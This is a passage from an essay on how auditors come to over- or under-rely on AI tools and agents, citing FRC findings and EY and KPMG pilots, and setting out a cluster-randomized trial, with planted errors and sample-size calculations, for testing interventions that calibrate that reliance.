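If those worries are justified, some interventions will stop working as today's juniors become seniors. The weakness prompt that Glover and colleagues tested helped seniors, who knew what made a test imprecise, but had no detectable effect on students. A senior who has only reviewed a tool's tests may respond like the students.

Firms could settle many of these questions with their own data, but the FRC found that none of the six formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality. Firms that monitored tools mostly counted how many teams used the popular ones, typically to manage software licences. One firm compared usage with targets. Such a target encourages teams to rely on tools whether or not that reliance is appropriate, because they can meet it by following wrong outputs. The FRC collected this information in 2024, and some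 firms said they were developing better measures, so practice may have improved since.

Inspection results are a poor substitute. *AI* (2026), a post on a US corporate-law site, reports that EY's deficiency rate in PCAOB inspections fell from 28% in 2024 to 5% in 2025. EY credits a $1 billion investment that included AI, but also training and a reorganisation of its teams' work. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much each change contributed or how much the rate depended on which audits the inspectors picked.

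KPMG has come closer to a controlled comparison. *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the firm ran an AI-driven audit of one mid-sized listed company alongside the conventional audit. More than 100 AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, worked on every phase (Monitor, *KPMG preizkusil AI agente*, 2026). The formal opinion still rested on the conventional audit. KPMG said the agents asked better questions than its accountants about some aspects of the client's finances (The Irish Times, *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness*, 2026). In one area, a person had to step in because an agent could not correctly compare regulations with the company's documents.

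The pilot covered one company, and KPMG evaluated its own results. It compared agents with people, whereas a test of reliance would compare people who use the agents in different ways. Still, the pilot shows that a large firm can run two versions of the same audit side by side.

No published study appears to have randomly assigned auditors or teams inside a firm to an intervention to calibrate reliance. Jarijch's *Impact of Process Mining Tools on Process Analysis* comes closest, with a planned case study at a Big 4 firm that will measure auditors' skills before and after an automation tool is introduced. Measuring skills at both points could reveal losses that a survey would miss. But the sample is small, the methods are mainly qualitative, and the plan describes no control group, so other changes at the firm could produce the same pattern.

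### Tools that make fewer mistakes

Most of the experiments describe systems from about 2019 to 2024 that produce one figure or score. KPMG Norway introduced AI agents in 2025. Its head of audit, Anfinn Fardal, says in *Accelerating the use of AI in auditing* (Kragh, 2026) that they now perform whole audit tasks, such as searching contracts for obligations missing from the accounts. EY began rolling out agents to its audit teams in April 2026 and expects them to be involved in every step of an audit within two years, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Weaves Advanced AI Into Corporate Financial Audits Globally* (2026).

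Some interventions are hard to apply when auditors use AI agents. An auditor can record a first judgment before seeing one loan grade, but not before each step of an agent's search through hundreds of contracts. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) warns that a trivial error in one part of such a system can grow as other parts process it. People still approve the next step at certain control points, but automation bias can lead them to do so without checking it properly.

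The FRC also separates the risk of a deficient output from the risk that auditors misuse a sound one. Suppose a tool finds the lease clauses in a set of contracts and summarises them. An auditor who assumes the summary covers the whole contracts has over-relied on a correct output, and a more accurate tool would not prevent this mistake.

The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) points out that the FRC expects people who review AI outputs to be competent to spot deficiencies and alert to automation bias. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI*, a practitioner named Clark regrets that the guidance covers process and compliance in great detail but gives automation bias only one paragraph.

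Better tools also change how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose auditors can tell right outputs from wrong ones as well as those under intervention Y in the earlier example, following 83% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones. Suppose also, as before, that following a wrong output does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

| Per 1,000 outputs | 10% of outputs wrong | 1% of outputs wrong |
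|---|---|---|
| Right outputs rejected | 150 | 165 |
| Wrong outputs followed | 20 | 2 |
| Total cost | 350 | 185 |
| Total cost of following everything | 1,000 | 100 |

With the more accurate tool, these careful auditors do worse than auditors who follow every output without reading it, unless following a wrong output does more than about 21 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. With the weaker tool, a ratio of two is enough. A ratio above 21 is plausible for an output that could hide a material misstatement, but less so for a small routine entry. As tools improve, firms should gain more from reducing under-reliance on routine outputs and from reserving close checks for the few outputs that could hide a material misstatement.

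Rare errors are also harder to learn from. An auditor who examines 30 outputs has a 96% chance of seeing at least one error if 10% are wrong, but only a 26% chance if 1% are wrong. Most users of the better tool would see no errors in 30 outputs, which should make them less averse to using it but also give them less reason to keep checking it. Fardal says KPMG's system scores every transaction "so we don't miss anything important", though he adds that auditors stay in the loop. Scoring every transaction does not guarantee that nothing important is missed, since the tool in the ledger example scored every entry and still missed ten misstatements.

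### A trial that a firm could run

A firm could test an intervention by assigning whole engagement teams to it at random. Teammates share a manager, a client and a budget, so an intervention for half a team would soon affect the other half. Firms told the FRC that they already pilot new tools on selected audits, and they could choose the teams for these pilots at random. Some firms run pilots on lower-risk audits, which is a sensible place to start, but the results might not carry over to clients with more complex accounts.

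Suppose the firm wants to test a one-page list of a tool's typical failures. The trial could run as follows:

1. The firm pairs teams with similar clients. One team in each pair, chosen at random, gets the list, and both use the same tool.
2. Specialists outside the teams plant a few known errors among the outputs, such as a missing flag on a misstated entry. They also pick out sound outputs whose answers they have confirmed by full testing.
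3. Auditors record a final judgment on every output. On a random selection, they also record a first judgment before they see the output, since recording one every time could change how they work.
4. The specialists count accepted errors and rejected sound outputs twice, once when the senior signs off and again after the manager and partner have reviewed the work. They also count hours.
5. The specialists remove every planted error and correct the file before the partner signs the opinion.

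The two counts in step 4 would show whether a gain among seniors remains after review. The firm could compare the first month with the last to see whether the effect wears off.

Planting errors is the hardest part of the trial. Firms can't risk leaving one in a real audit, so they may prefer to plant them in a copy of the client's data and run the trial alongside the real audit, as KPMG did with its agents. But auditors may take less care with a copy. If the firm tells both groups that it sometimes plants errors, both will probably look harder than usual, and the trial could understate how much they normally miss. The firm also has to keep planted errors rare, because auditors who find one in every ten outputs would learn to distrust a tool that is otherwise wrong once in a hundred.

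The number of teams matters more than the number of auditors, because teammates tend to get similar results. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between teams. The trial then has the precision of a smaller one with unrelated auditors:

Effective number of auditors = actual number / [1 + (auditors per team − 1) × correlation]

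Assume a correlation of 0.2.

| Teams | Auditors per team | Actual auditors | Effective auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 56 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 71 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 111 |

Adding 100 auditors to the first trial raises the effective number of auditors by only about 16 if they join existing teams, but by 56 if they form new ones. Twenty teams of any size can't provide more information than 20 / 0.2 = 100 unrelated auditors.

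To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, a trial would need about 63 auditors in each group if their results were unrelated. With teams of five and a correlation of 0.2 between teammates' results, it would need 63 × 1.8 = 113 auditors, or 23 teams, in each group. That makes 46 teams and 230 auditors in total, which a Big 4 firm could manage in one busy season. The true correlation for audit teams is uncertain, so the firm should estimate it in a pilot. If it is 0.05, 16 teams in each group would be enough.

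The analysis has to account for teams as well. If the firm analyzed 200 auditors in 20 teams as 200 unrelated people, an intervention with no effect would appear statistically significant about 24% of the time instead of 5%.
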